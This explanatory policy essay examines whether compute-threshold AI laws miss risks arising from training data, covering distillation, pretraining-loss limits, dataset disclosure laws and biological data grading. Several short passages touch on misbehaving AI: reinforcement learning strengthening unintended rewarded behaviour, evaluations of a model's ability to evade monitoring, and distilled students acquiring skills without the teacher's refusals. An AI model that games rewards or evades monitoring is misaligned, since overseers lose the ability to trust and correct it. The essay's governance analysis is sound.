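The filtered models kept the general skill of reading a passage and drawing conclusions from it, as well as most of their knowledge of neighboring fields. Dispositions, such as a tendency to produce toxic text or to comply with harmful requests, also seem to depend less on particular documents. O'Brien and colleagues point to two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, whereas a disposition can emerge without precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety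 Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviors.

None of these language-model experiments tested whether a filtered model could help someone through a long practical task, which draws on factual knowledge, planning and troubleshooting. Filtering removes factual knowledge much more reliably than it removes planning or troubleshooting skills, and an agent with a search engine may be able to look up the facts it lacks.

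## Do rules aimed at models miss risks that come from data?

The strictest duties in the EU's and California's AI laws apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, regardless of their training data. Such rules cover most models with broad new abilities, but they can miss specialized models, low-compute improvements made after pretraining, and models trained on a larger model's outputs.

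### Current laws and their thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a model's developer. The EU and two American states have one, while the US federal government relies mostly on voluntary measures that don't mention compute:

| Measure | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, which it presumes to pose "systemic risk" | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
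| California's SB 53 | Models above 10^26 FLOP, with the strictest duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's law | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models above a classified level of cyber capability | Voluntary |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed it | Voluntary |

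Above the EU's threshold, developers must test their models for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties, and one of its criteria is the size or quality of the training data. The EU can therefore consider data, but only case by case. California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and its law counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for pretraining.

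*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) sets its threshold by what a model can do. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of cyber capability. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order doesn't authorize mandatory licensing. Capability tests should detect an ability whether it came from more compute or better data, but the order's tests cover only cyber risks.

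In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that the companies have until December 31 to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. But the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor are not yet fully defined, so it is unclear whether they will include training data. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) reports that in October the administration also made security incident reporting mandatory for AI companies, with no stated penalties.

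Congress is considering stricter rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. One, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also let a federal agency require limits on how fast a developer's models improve, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Training data is such an input, so the agency could presumably limit it as well as compute. None of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas a June draft by two House members would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

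### The argument of Gupta and colleagues

Gupta and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2024 that rules based on a model's size or compute ignore half of what makes it capable. They compared seven influential papers, laws and proposals, some of which set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and others 10^26. Some added a minimum number of parameters, and those that mentioned "large" training data didn't define the term. By an outside estimate, GPT-4 took about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the EU's threshold but below the one in the 2023 US executive order.

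This inconsistency is a nuisance for companies, but it doesn't show that compute is a poor measure of risk, because legislators could disagree just as easily about a limit on tokens. California and New York have since adopted the same threshold.

Gupta and colleagues also argue that models are becoming so efficient that the next generation could be more capable and still fall below the threshold. Their main example is a series of vision transformers. In less than a year, the best ImageNet accuracy among comparable models rose from 81.8 to 84.4 percent, while the number of operations needed to classify a single image fell from 17.6 to 10.2 billion. The threshold applies to the operations used in training, so these figures have no direct bearing on it.

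Other evidence supports the claim better. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, as Ho and colleagues estimate, it falls tenfold in 28 months. At the rate Patel and Han measured in small models, 1.57× a year, the same drop takes about five years. At either rate, a fixed threshold will eventually exclude models as capable as those it once covered. This may already have happened in California. Sam McCandlish says most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and if his figure includes post-training, California's definition of a frontier model excludes some of the strongest models in the world.

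Lawmakers can respond by lowering the threshold. The European Commission can adjust its own, and California's law calls for a yearly review of its definitions. But a lower threshold would also cover more models that pose little risk.

### The segmentation example

Gupta and colleagues next argue that small models with the right data can match much larger ones. Their main example is RefCOCO, a test in which a model must outline the object that a phrase describes, such as one particular person in a photograph. The score is the area where the model's outline and the correct one overlap, divided by the total area the two cover, averaged over many images.

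UniLSeg, a model with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. The gap is 8.3 points, although the paper's caption gives it as 9.4. A network can clearly beat one 18 times its size on a single task, and this task matters for security because the same skill can help assess damaged buildings or select targets. A rule based on parameter count would regulate the larger model, even though the smaller one is better at this task.

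But the example doesn't show that data made the difference. UniLSeg is designed for segmentation, while PaliGemma is a general-purpose model that writes text and has to describe each outline with a short string of special tokens. Image resolution matters too. PaliGemma's 73.4 is its score at the lowest of the three resolutions Google reported. At the highest, a version with the same number of parameters scored 76.9, which reduces the gap to less than five points. Isolating the effect of data would require training one of the two networks separately on each model's training data.

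Ye and colleagues' study, which used 817 worked solutions, is stronger evidence that a small dataset can produce a large gain, although the solutions helped a model with weaker pretraining much less.

### Capability as a property of model and data together

Gupta and colleagues conclude from these examples that capability depends on the combination of a model and its data, including any data it receives at deployment. They suggest that a hypothetical model with trillions of parameters, trained only on Shakespeare, might never be able to reason about chemical weapons. The filtering experiments support this conclusion, since models trained without technical biology text knew much less about the subject.

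They also suggest that a model needs enough parameters to become fluent, after which better data helps more than greater size. This is less convincing because, in the scaling law, limited size and limited data each add to the model's error at every scale, and there is no point at which one replaces the other as the main limit. But the law describes only the amount of data, so the suggestion could still be right about the content of the data.

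The paper names two assumptions that, if wrong, would mean reconsidering its conclusions. One is that powerful models can't reason without having memorized some data. The other is that methods for shrinking a dataset to a few essential examples are still far off.

When Muennighoff and colleagues post-trained a model on 1,000 selected examples, it did about as well as one trained on the full set of 59,000. A rule that applied only above a certain number of examples would miss such a dataset, just as a rule based on parameter count missed UniLSeg. A regulator who wants to control data would have to examine its content.

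### Retrieval and derivation

Gupta and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can turn data into a risk. In retrieval, the model returns information it has received, such as a credit card number or a classified document, either from its training text or from a database that someone connects to it later. In derivation, the model combines separate pieces of information into something that none of them contains. In their example, a system given introductory physics and chemistry textbooks works out how to build a toy rocket. A more worrying case is a model that reads a description of a software vulnerability and writes the code to exploit it.

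Retrieval is easier to prevent because developers can remove a specific item from the training data. Removing it matters even in an enormous corpus, because models are more likely to memorize unusual or repeated passages than average ones. In one study cited in the paper, researchers extracted personal information about dozens of people from ChatGPT. If developers had left that information out of the training data, the model would have been extremely unlikely to produce it.

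Derivation is much harder to prevent by controlling data, because each piece of data may be harmless and useful. No regulator would ban physics and chemistry textbooks. For example, in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Hashim and colleagues report that the National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades. The companies haven't published the methods, but the models probably relied mostly on ordinary mathematics and code, which no reasonable data rule would remove.

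The distinction therefore supports adding rules about data while keeping rules about models. How well a model derives new information depends on its general ability, which compute thresholds and capability tests try to measure.

### Compute as a first filter

In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds on practical grounds: a developer can estimate training compute before a run starts, outsiders can check it, and no other measure of a model is available so early at so little cost. They proposed using compute only to decide which models to examine more closely. Tests of the finished model would then determine what safeguards it needs.

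This answers the complaint that compute doesn't measure risk precisely. A filter can flag many harmless models, because the tests will clear them. A dangerous model below the threshold is a harder problem, because it never undergoes the tests.

The best argument that such models are rare is that broad ability still depends heavily on compute. In the study of 809 language models, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance among the highest scorers. Efficiency gains may also favor large developers. The gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed were far larger at big training budgets than at small ones, so if they are right, small developers can't use the biggest advances to catch up.

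However, this argument works better for architecture than for data. Patel and Han found that better data gave a 12-fold gain at 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU's threshold. Quality filtering may be more useful to small models, which can't make good use of low-quality text. A developer with little compute can therefore benefit from a better corpus even if it gains little from the transformer.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in the same year that compute thresholds are likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023. The much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed it a year later, although Falcon had taken an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about five times as much as Llama. Hooker would prefer thresholds that move as the field changes and that combine compute with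 other signs of risk. Her position isn't far from that of Heim and Koessler, who also wouldn't let compute alone decide which safeguards a developer must use. She and they disagree mainly about how often a simple filter will miss something important.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that frontier AI laws largely assume that more capable AI comes from bigger pretraining runs, while developers have turned to having models reason longer when they are used. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports his concern. It finds that the best capability scores began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. California's law counts the compute used in reinforcement learning, but not the compute that a finished model uses to answer.

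### Distillation as a gap

Distillation lets a developer gain part of the benefit of someone else's training run by training on text that the resulting model produces. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a US congressional committee. Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that aimed to copy Gemini's reasoning.

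Training a student model on the 16 million exchanges would take little compute. If each exchange contains 2,000 tokens, the total is 32 billion tokens. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on all of them would take 6 × 32 billion × 32 billion, or about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is roughly 1/1,600 of the EU's threshold. A model that was below the threshold before this training would almost certainly still be below it afterwards.

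The laws only partly address this. California counts all the compute used to train and modify the student, but its definition doesn't mention the teacher's. The EU AI Act's introductory text includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. That would cover the compute used to write the teacher's answers, but apparently not the far larger amount used to train the teacher.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further, also covering any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. Even this bill might have missed the example above. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 percent of its top speed would need about 4,300 hours to train the student. At $3 an hour, that costs around $13,000, not including the teacher's answers or any failed attempts.

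The companies' reports don't show how much the students gained. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of this, since the experiments on post-training showed that a stronger model isn't always a better teacher. The companies also have a commercial interest in restricting their competitors. But Anthropic's warning that a student may acquire its teacher's skills without the safeguards is plausible, because a developer can leave the teacher's refusals out of the training set.

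Stricter account checks would help only with closed models. Anyone can run an open model such as QwQ-32B and collect its outputs without the developer's permission.

### Limits on pretraining loss

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed a different kind of threshold in November 2026. Developers would agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale.

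GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. OpenAI's models would reach that range about five to six months after it at the pace that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate for 2026, or roughly three to four years after it at the pace of 2022 to 2025. The urgency of the proposal therefore depends heavily on whether the recent acceleration is real and will last.

A loss limit would address part of the problem that Gupta and colleagues describe. Better pretraining data can lower the loss without more compute, so a developer couldn't avoid the limit just by improving its corpus. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks loss is a much better basis for pacing development than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

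Kaplan replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. One is that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 showed, so a limit on loss covers data used in pretraining but not data used later.

Developers could also manipulate the measurement. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan points out that how a developer organizes training or formats the evaluation can change the result. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable.

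In a subtler version, a model always gives 5 percent of its probability to a meaningless token that never appears in real text. This raises its loss by −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, equivalent to nearly four months of progress at OpenAI's pace in 2026. Software could discard the token whenever the model writes, so its answers would be unaffected. An auditor with access to the model would quickly detect this trick, but would have a much harder time judging a developer that moved its best code from pretraining to a later stage, because developers also do this for legitimate reasons.

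Kaplan's other objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes his warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". The concern is reasonable because reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns a high reward, even if the developer didn't intend it. But nobody has tested how much effort would shift, and companies are already expanding reinforcement learning without any limit on loss.

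Comparing models from different companies is a more practical difficulty. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token and would make Anthropic's models seem closer to any shared limit. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this fairly easily with a common test set. Measuring loss in bits per byte would remove most of the tokenizer problem, but models trained on text similar to the test set would still have a lower loss.

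Larsen and colleagues support a loss limit despite these problems, if a reasonable third party administers it. They think that egregious manipulation would probably be discovered and that developers could improve the standard over time. They are more worried that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force. If a company then broke the limit, or someone stole the methods, AI could advance very quickly. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, a limit on pretraining loss would come too late to prevent the development that most concerns them.

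Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The Rupture Brief adds that he wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies. Such evaluations would detect gains from any kind of training data if the tests cover the right abilities.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) instead proposes restricting how much compute companies use to improve their models. It treats activities that need little compute as negligible, which is a doubtful assumption for data. The rule would slow the next base model but not low-compute improvements to existing ones, such as fine-tuning on 1,000 well-chosen examples.

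### Abilities and changes that fall below every threshold

Rules based on compute or general capability are most useful when a dangerous ability requires many skills at once, such as planning, programming and recovering from mistakes. The first model to have such an ability will probably come from a very large training effort, which regulators can identify in advance. They will have more trouble with the cheaper models that follow.

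Rules aimed at models more easily miss small updates to an existing model. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the Qwen2.5 model that Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned, a third is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 46,000 times the compute they used. The threshold sensibly protects people who make harmless changes, but it doesn't account for what the model learns from the new data.

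Rules that apply before release can't cover documents a user supplies afterwards. Evaluators can still estimate the danger by giving the model a search engine and relevant documents during the test. A model that scores poorly from memory may do well when given the right paper, as the filtered biology models did.

The clearest gap is in specialized scientific models. ESMC 6B, the protein language model inside ESMFold2, took 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP to train, far below both the EU's and California's thresholds. The 2023 US executive order, which AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists as defunct, had a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. ESMC 6B would have exceeded the lower threshold, so the order would have required its developer to report on it, which the current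 thresholds don't. That doesn't mean the model is dangerous. A government could bring back such a provision without inspecting the training data itself, because it would only need to know how much compute a developer used and what kind of data the model learned from.

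## Rules and proposals that govern data directly

Laws in the EU and the United States regulate training data, but most were written to protect privacy, copyright and consumers, not to limit what a model can do. A proposal to grade biological datasets by hazard is more directly aimed at limiting capability, though it could do little about data that is already public.

| Rule | Who must comply | Since | Does it reach deployment-time data? |
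|---|---|---|---|
| EU summary of training content | Providers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Only if the model learns from it |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI for public use | January 2026 | No |
| US bulk-data rule | Americans who deal with certain foreign countries | April 2025 | Yes, for the transfers it covers |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Most organizations that use personal data | May 2018 | Yes, if the data is personal |
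| Laws on child sexual abuse material | Anyone who holds or shares it | Before modern AI | Yes |

### The EU's summary of training content

The EU requires a public summary of training content for all general-purpose models, including free, open-source models and models far below its threshold for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. Providers must name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains that supplied the most content. For licensed data, they need only state that they have licenses and for what kinds of media.

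The form reveals little about the amount or mixture of data. Providers tick one of three boxes for the amount of text, and the middle box covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. OpenWebText's 9 billion or so tokens and Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens would both fall in that box. Providers are also asked how they remove illegal content, but not how they select data to make the model more capable. In the experiments on web text, better selection was a major source of the gains. A provider could therefore complete the form honestly without revealing why its data works so well. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, makes the broader complaint that such laws leave the practices and reasoning behind datasets hidden.

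The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

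### California's AB 2013 and the xAI lawsuit

California's law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024), requires developers to post twelve items of information on their websites, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information. Developers must also state whether they cleaned or processed the data, and why. The law covers systems released since 2022 and any update that materially changes how a system performs.

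Fine-tuning can count as such an update. A company that publicly released a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples might have to describe those examples under California's law, even if the EU's one-third rule exempted it from a developer's duties. The California law has no size threshold and no general exemption for open-weight models, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). It also sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

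Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general over the state's training data law in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI also objects that the law is vague and forces it to speak. California replies that it asks only for high-level facts about a product and that xAI hasn't identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal.

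A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and, according to Popular AI, had not published a decision ten days later. The duty remains in force. According to a Lawfare analysis, the ruling will likely influence how courts treat other AI transparency laws. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply.

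The Knight Institute, a free-speech group, supports the law in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that users need this information to make informed choices. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a brief from AI researchers who warn that undisclosed data can hide contaminated benchmarks. The debate over Qwen's mathematics scores showed that this is a real problem, but current disclosures are too general to expose it. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material and information from users, so readers can't tell whether a particular test was in the training set.

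### Bulk data, privacy and child protection

The US Justice Department's bulk-data rule restricts transfers of Americans' sensitive data to six countries of concern, including China and Russia, and to people and companies tied to them. It covers, for example, the genomes of more than 100 people or the health records of more than 10,000, even if the data is anonymized. Americans may not sell such data to these recipients or give them any access to bulk genomic data. Some other transactions, such as vendor contracts, are allowed if they meet security requirements.

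The rule can also apply to a finished model. One of its official examples is a chatbot that can reproduce the health records it was trained on. A developer who knows or should know this may not sell access to the buyers the rule covers. But the rule excludes pathogen data, even when it is embedded in a human dataset, so it doesn't protect the data that biosecurity researchers worry about most.

The GDPR requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, including training. In December 2024, European data protection authorities concluded that regulators can order a developer to erase an unlawful dataset or even the model trained on it. The US Federal Trade Commission used a similar remedy in a 2022 settlement that required the company behind Kurbo, a weight-loss app, to delete data collected from children without parental consent and any algorithms built with it.

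Laws against child sexual abuse material apply to a training set as they do to any other collection. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory confirmed more than 1,000 links to such images in LAION-5B, an index of over 5 billion captioned web images. LAION, the nonprofit that built it, took the index offline and later released a cleaned version. Gupta and colleagues argue that governments should extend existing laws of this kind to AI because they can prevent a harmful ability before training begins. This approach works best when the individual item is unlawful or clearly sensitive, and most technical knowledge is neither.

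### Grading biological data by hazard

In *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), Bloomfield, Black and colleagues propose rules for some of the data that biological models learn from. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* describes the system, which has five Biosecurity Data Levels. It assigns types of data to levels by how much they would be expected to contribute to dangerous abilities in a model trained on them, and places stricter restrictions on more hazardous data.

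Most data would stay open. *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, puts the restricted share at about 1 percent. This would mainly be data linking pathogen sequences to properties such as how easily the pathogens spread.

The case for control is stronger if good data is hard to replace. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) summarizes a National Academies report that found well-curated biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures. The filtering experiments also support control. Further training on the missing data restored most of what the protein models had lost, with modest resources, so filtering a model is of little use if anyone can download the data and restore the ability.

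However, thousands of viral genomes are already public, and Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that such data can't be recalled. The proposal would therefore work best for new experimental results, which it covers under separate rules.

Axios reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed governing certain biological data the way sensitive health records are governed. It contrasts this with the Trump administration's push for speed and its Genesis Mission, which aims to train AI on huge scientific datasets. The proposal and the mission conflict only if the mission needs the restricted data or opens it to others.

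NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would control access to the models instead of the data, with stricter checks on users of riskier tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) treats the two approaches as complementary. That seems right, because data controls can still keep people from retraining a downloaded model, which access checks can't do.

### The lower threshold for biological models

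The 2023 US executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological models instead of requiring anyone to grade datasets. Developers whose models exceeded this or the general threshold of 10^26 FLOP had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights and the results of safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

Like ESMC 6B, Evo 2 was trained with more compute than the biological threshold but less than the current EU and California thresholds. Its developers trained the 40-billion-parameter version on about 9.3 trillion tokens of DNA, which takes roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 22 times the biological threshold.

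The lower threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. A developer could train a general model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and devote 2 percent of that to protein sequences. That would be 10^24 FLOP of biological training, ten times the lower threshold, but the model would exceed neither limit because it isn't primarily biological. Tu's evidence that Claude models learned from large numbers of protein sequences suggests that this case is realistic. A threshold for the compute spent on biological data, whatever else the model learns, would close this gap, but the regulator would have to verify the mix of training data.

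### Proving what a model was trained on

Even a court can struggle to establish what a developer used. In a copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data. The judge called this "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The EU's AI Office plans to check only whether providers have filled in the form correctly, not whether they used a specific work.

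Testing a finished model seldom settles whether a particular text was in its training data. In 2024, Duan and colleagues tried to tell which texts Pythia models had trained on by measuring how well the models predicted each text. Most of the methods barely beat guessing, partly because the models had seen each training text only about once. Such tests work better for text that a model has memorized.

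In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed that developers give an auditor full access to their data, code and saved copies of the model from different points in training. The auditor repeats some stretches of training and checks that each ends at the next saved copy. But if there are 1,000 stretches and the developer has hidden data in one, an auditor who repeats 20 at random has only a 2 percent chance of finding it. Other checks can help the auditor choose where to look, but a small dataset with a large effect on the model is still the easiest kind to hide.

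Gupta and colleagues recommend standard records of where each part of a dataset came from. These records would make an honest developer's data much easier to inspect, but they can't prove that a developer has listed everything.

### Synthetic and distilled data

The EU form deals with distillation more directly than California's law does. A provider must name any general-purpose model on the market that it used to generate training data. For an unreleased model, it must give other information, which can include a general description of that model's training data. California requires developers to state only whether they used synthetic data.

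Under the EU rule, an honest provider would disclose which teacher model's outputs it used to train a student model, but a company that collected a competitor's outputs through fraudulent accounts has an obvious reason to hide this.

Synthetic data creates another problem for grading biological data. A model trained on restricted data could produce predictions that contain much of the same information. People could use those predictions to get around the restrictions unless regulators graded them as a new dataset.

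### Harmless data in dangerous combinations

Some rules already cover combinations of data that regulators can list in advance. In 2024 the child-safety nonprofit Thorn and several AI companies agreed to principles that include keeping images of children apart from adult sexual content in training data. Each kind of image can be legal, but a model trained on both can combine them.

This is much harder in science, where nobody can list every dangerous combination. Grading biological data can remove the most informative examples, but not what a model infers from the rest. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiment, larger models that had not trained on any viral proteins still made about a third of the usual improvement on them. Stricter grading would restrict more ordinary biology and still leave general reasoning intact.

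Gupta and colleagues suggest evaluating the model and its data together. For each risky task, they would measure how fluent and how accurate the answers are, then have the developer shrink the model or remove particular data. This approach rightly focuses on the resulting ability, but the framework was still under development in 2024 and would need the same kind of capability tests as rules aimed at models.

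### Information supplied only at deployment

The EU summary leaves out retrieved documents and other inputs unless the model "actively learns" from them. Test-time training, which temporarily updates the weights on a user's examples, could therefore make the rule apply to those examples, even though it doesn't apply when they appear in an ordinary prompt. California's law covers data the developer used for training, testing and validation, but not documents users supply.

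Laws that regulate data directly can apply whether or not a model is trained on it. The GDPR applies to personal information in a prompt, a search index or an agent's memory. The bulk-data rule could apply to a US hospital that pays a Chinese company to analyze the records of more than 10,000 patients with its chatbot, even if nobody trains a model on them. Controlling access to pathogen data would similarly keep people without permission from using it in training sets or prompts.

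None of these rules stops a user from giving an agent ordinary scientific papers. Anyone who wants to limit what the agent does with those papers has to rely on safeguards in the model or the service around it.

### Costs to open science and small developers

Developers who keep good records can comply with the disclosure laws fairly easily, and groups such as Ai2 that already publish their training text can do so most easily. The EU lets small companies list fewer domains, the top 5 percent or 1,000, whichever is lower, instead of the top 10 percent. California gives no similar relief, so an individual who releases a fine-tuned model to the public there can be required to disclose the same twelve items as OpenAI.

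xAI argues that even a partial list of sources could help rivals decide what to collect. The risk is real for an unusual dataset, but small for a category as broad as "public internet data". A rule detailed enough to explain a model's abilities would cost developers much more, because it would reveal the selection methods they compete on.

Access controls on biological data could do more damage if they delay urgent work. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this objection while praising the grading proposal. Researchers published the first SARS-CoV-2 genome on January 11, 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine's sequence two days later, so a week of identity checks would have been a significant delay. An exception for outbreaks would reduce the risk, but officials would need to be able to invoke it within hours.

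Controlled access need not slow all research. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) argues that American biological data is already scattered across systems that don't work together, and proposes a common framework for managed access. If one application replaced several, some researchers could get data faster. Those who now download everything freely would still lose time, and small laboratories without staff for the paperwork would probably lose the most.
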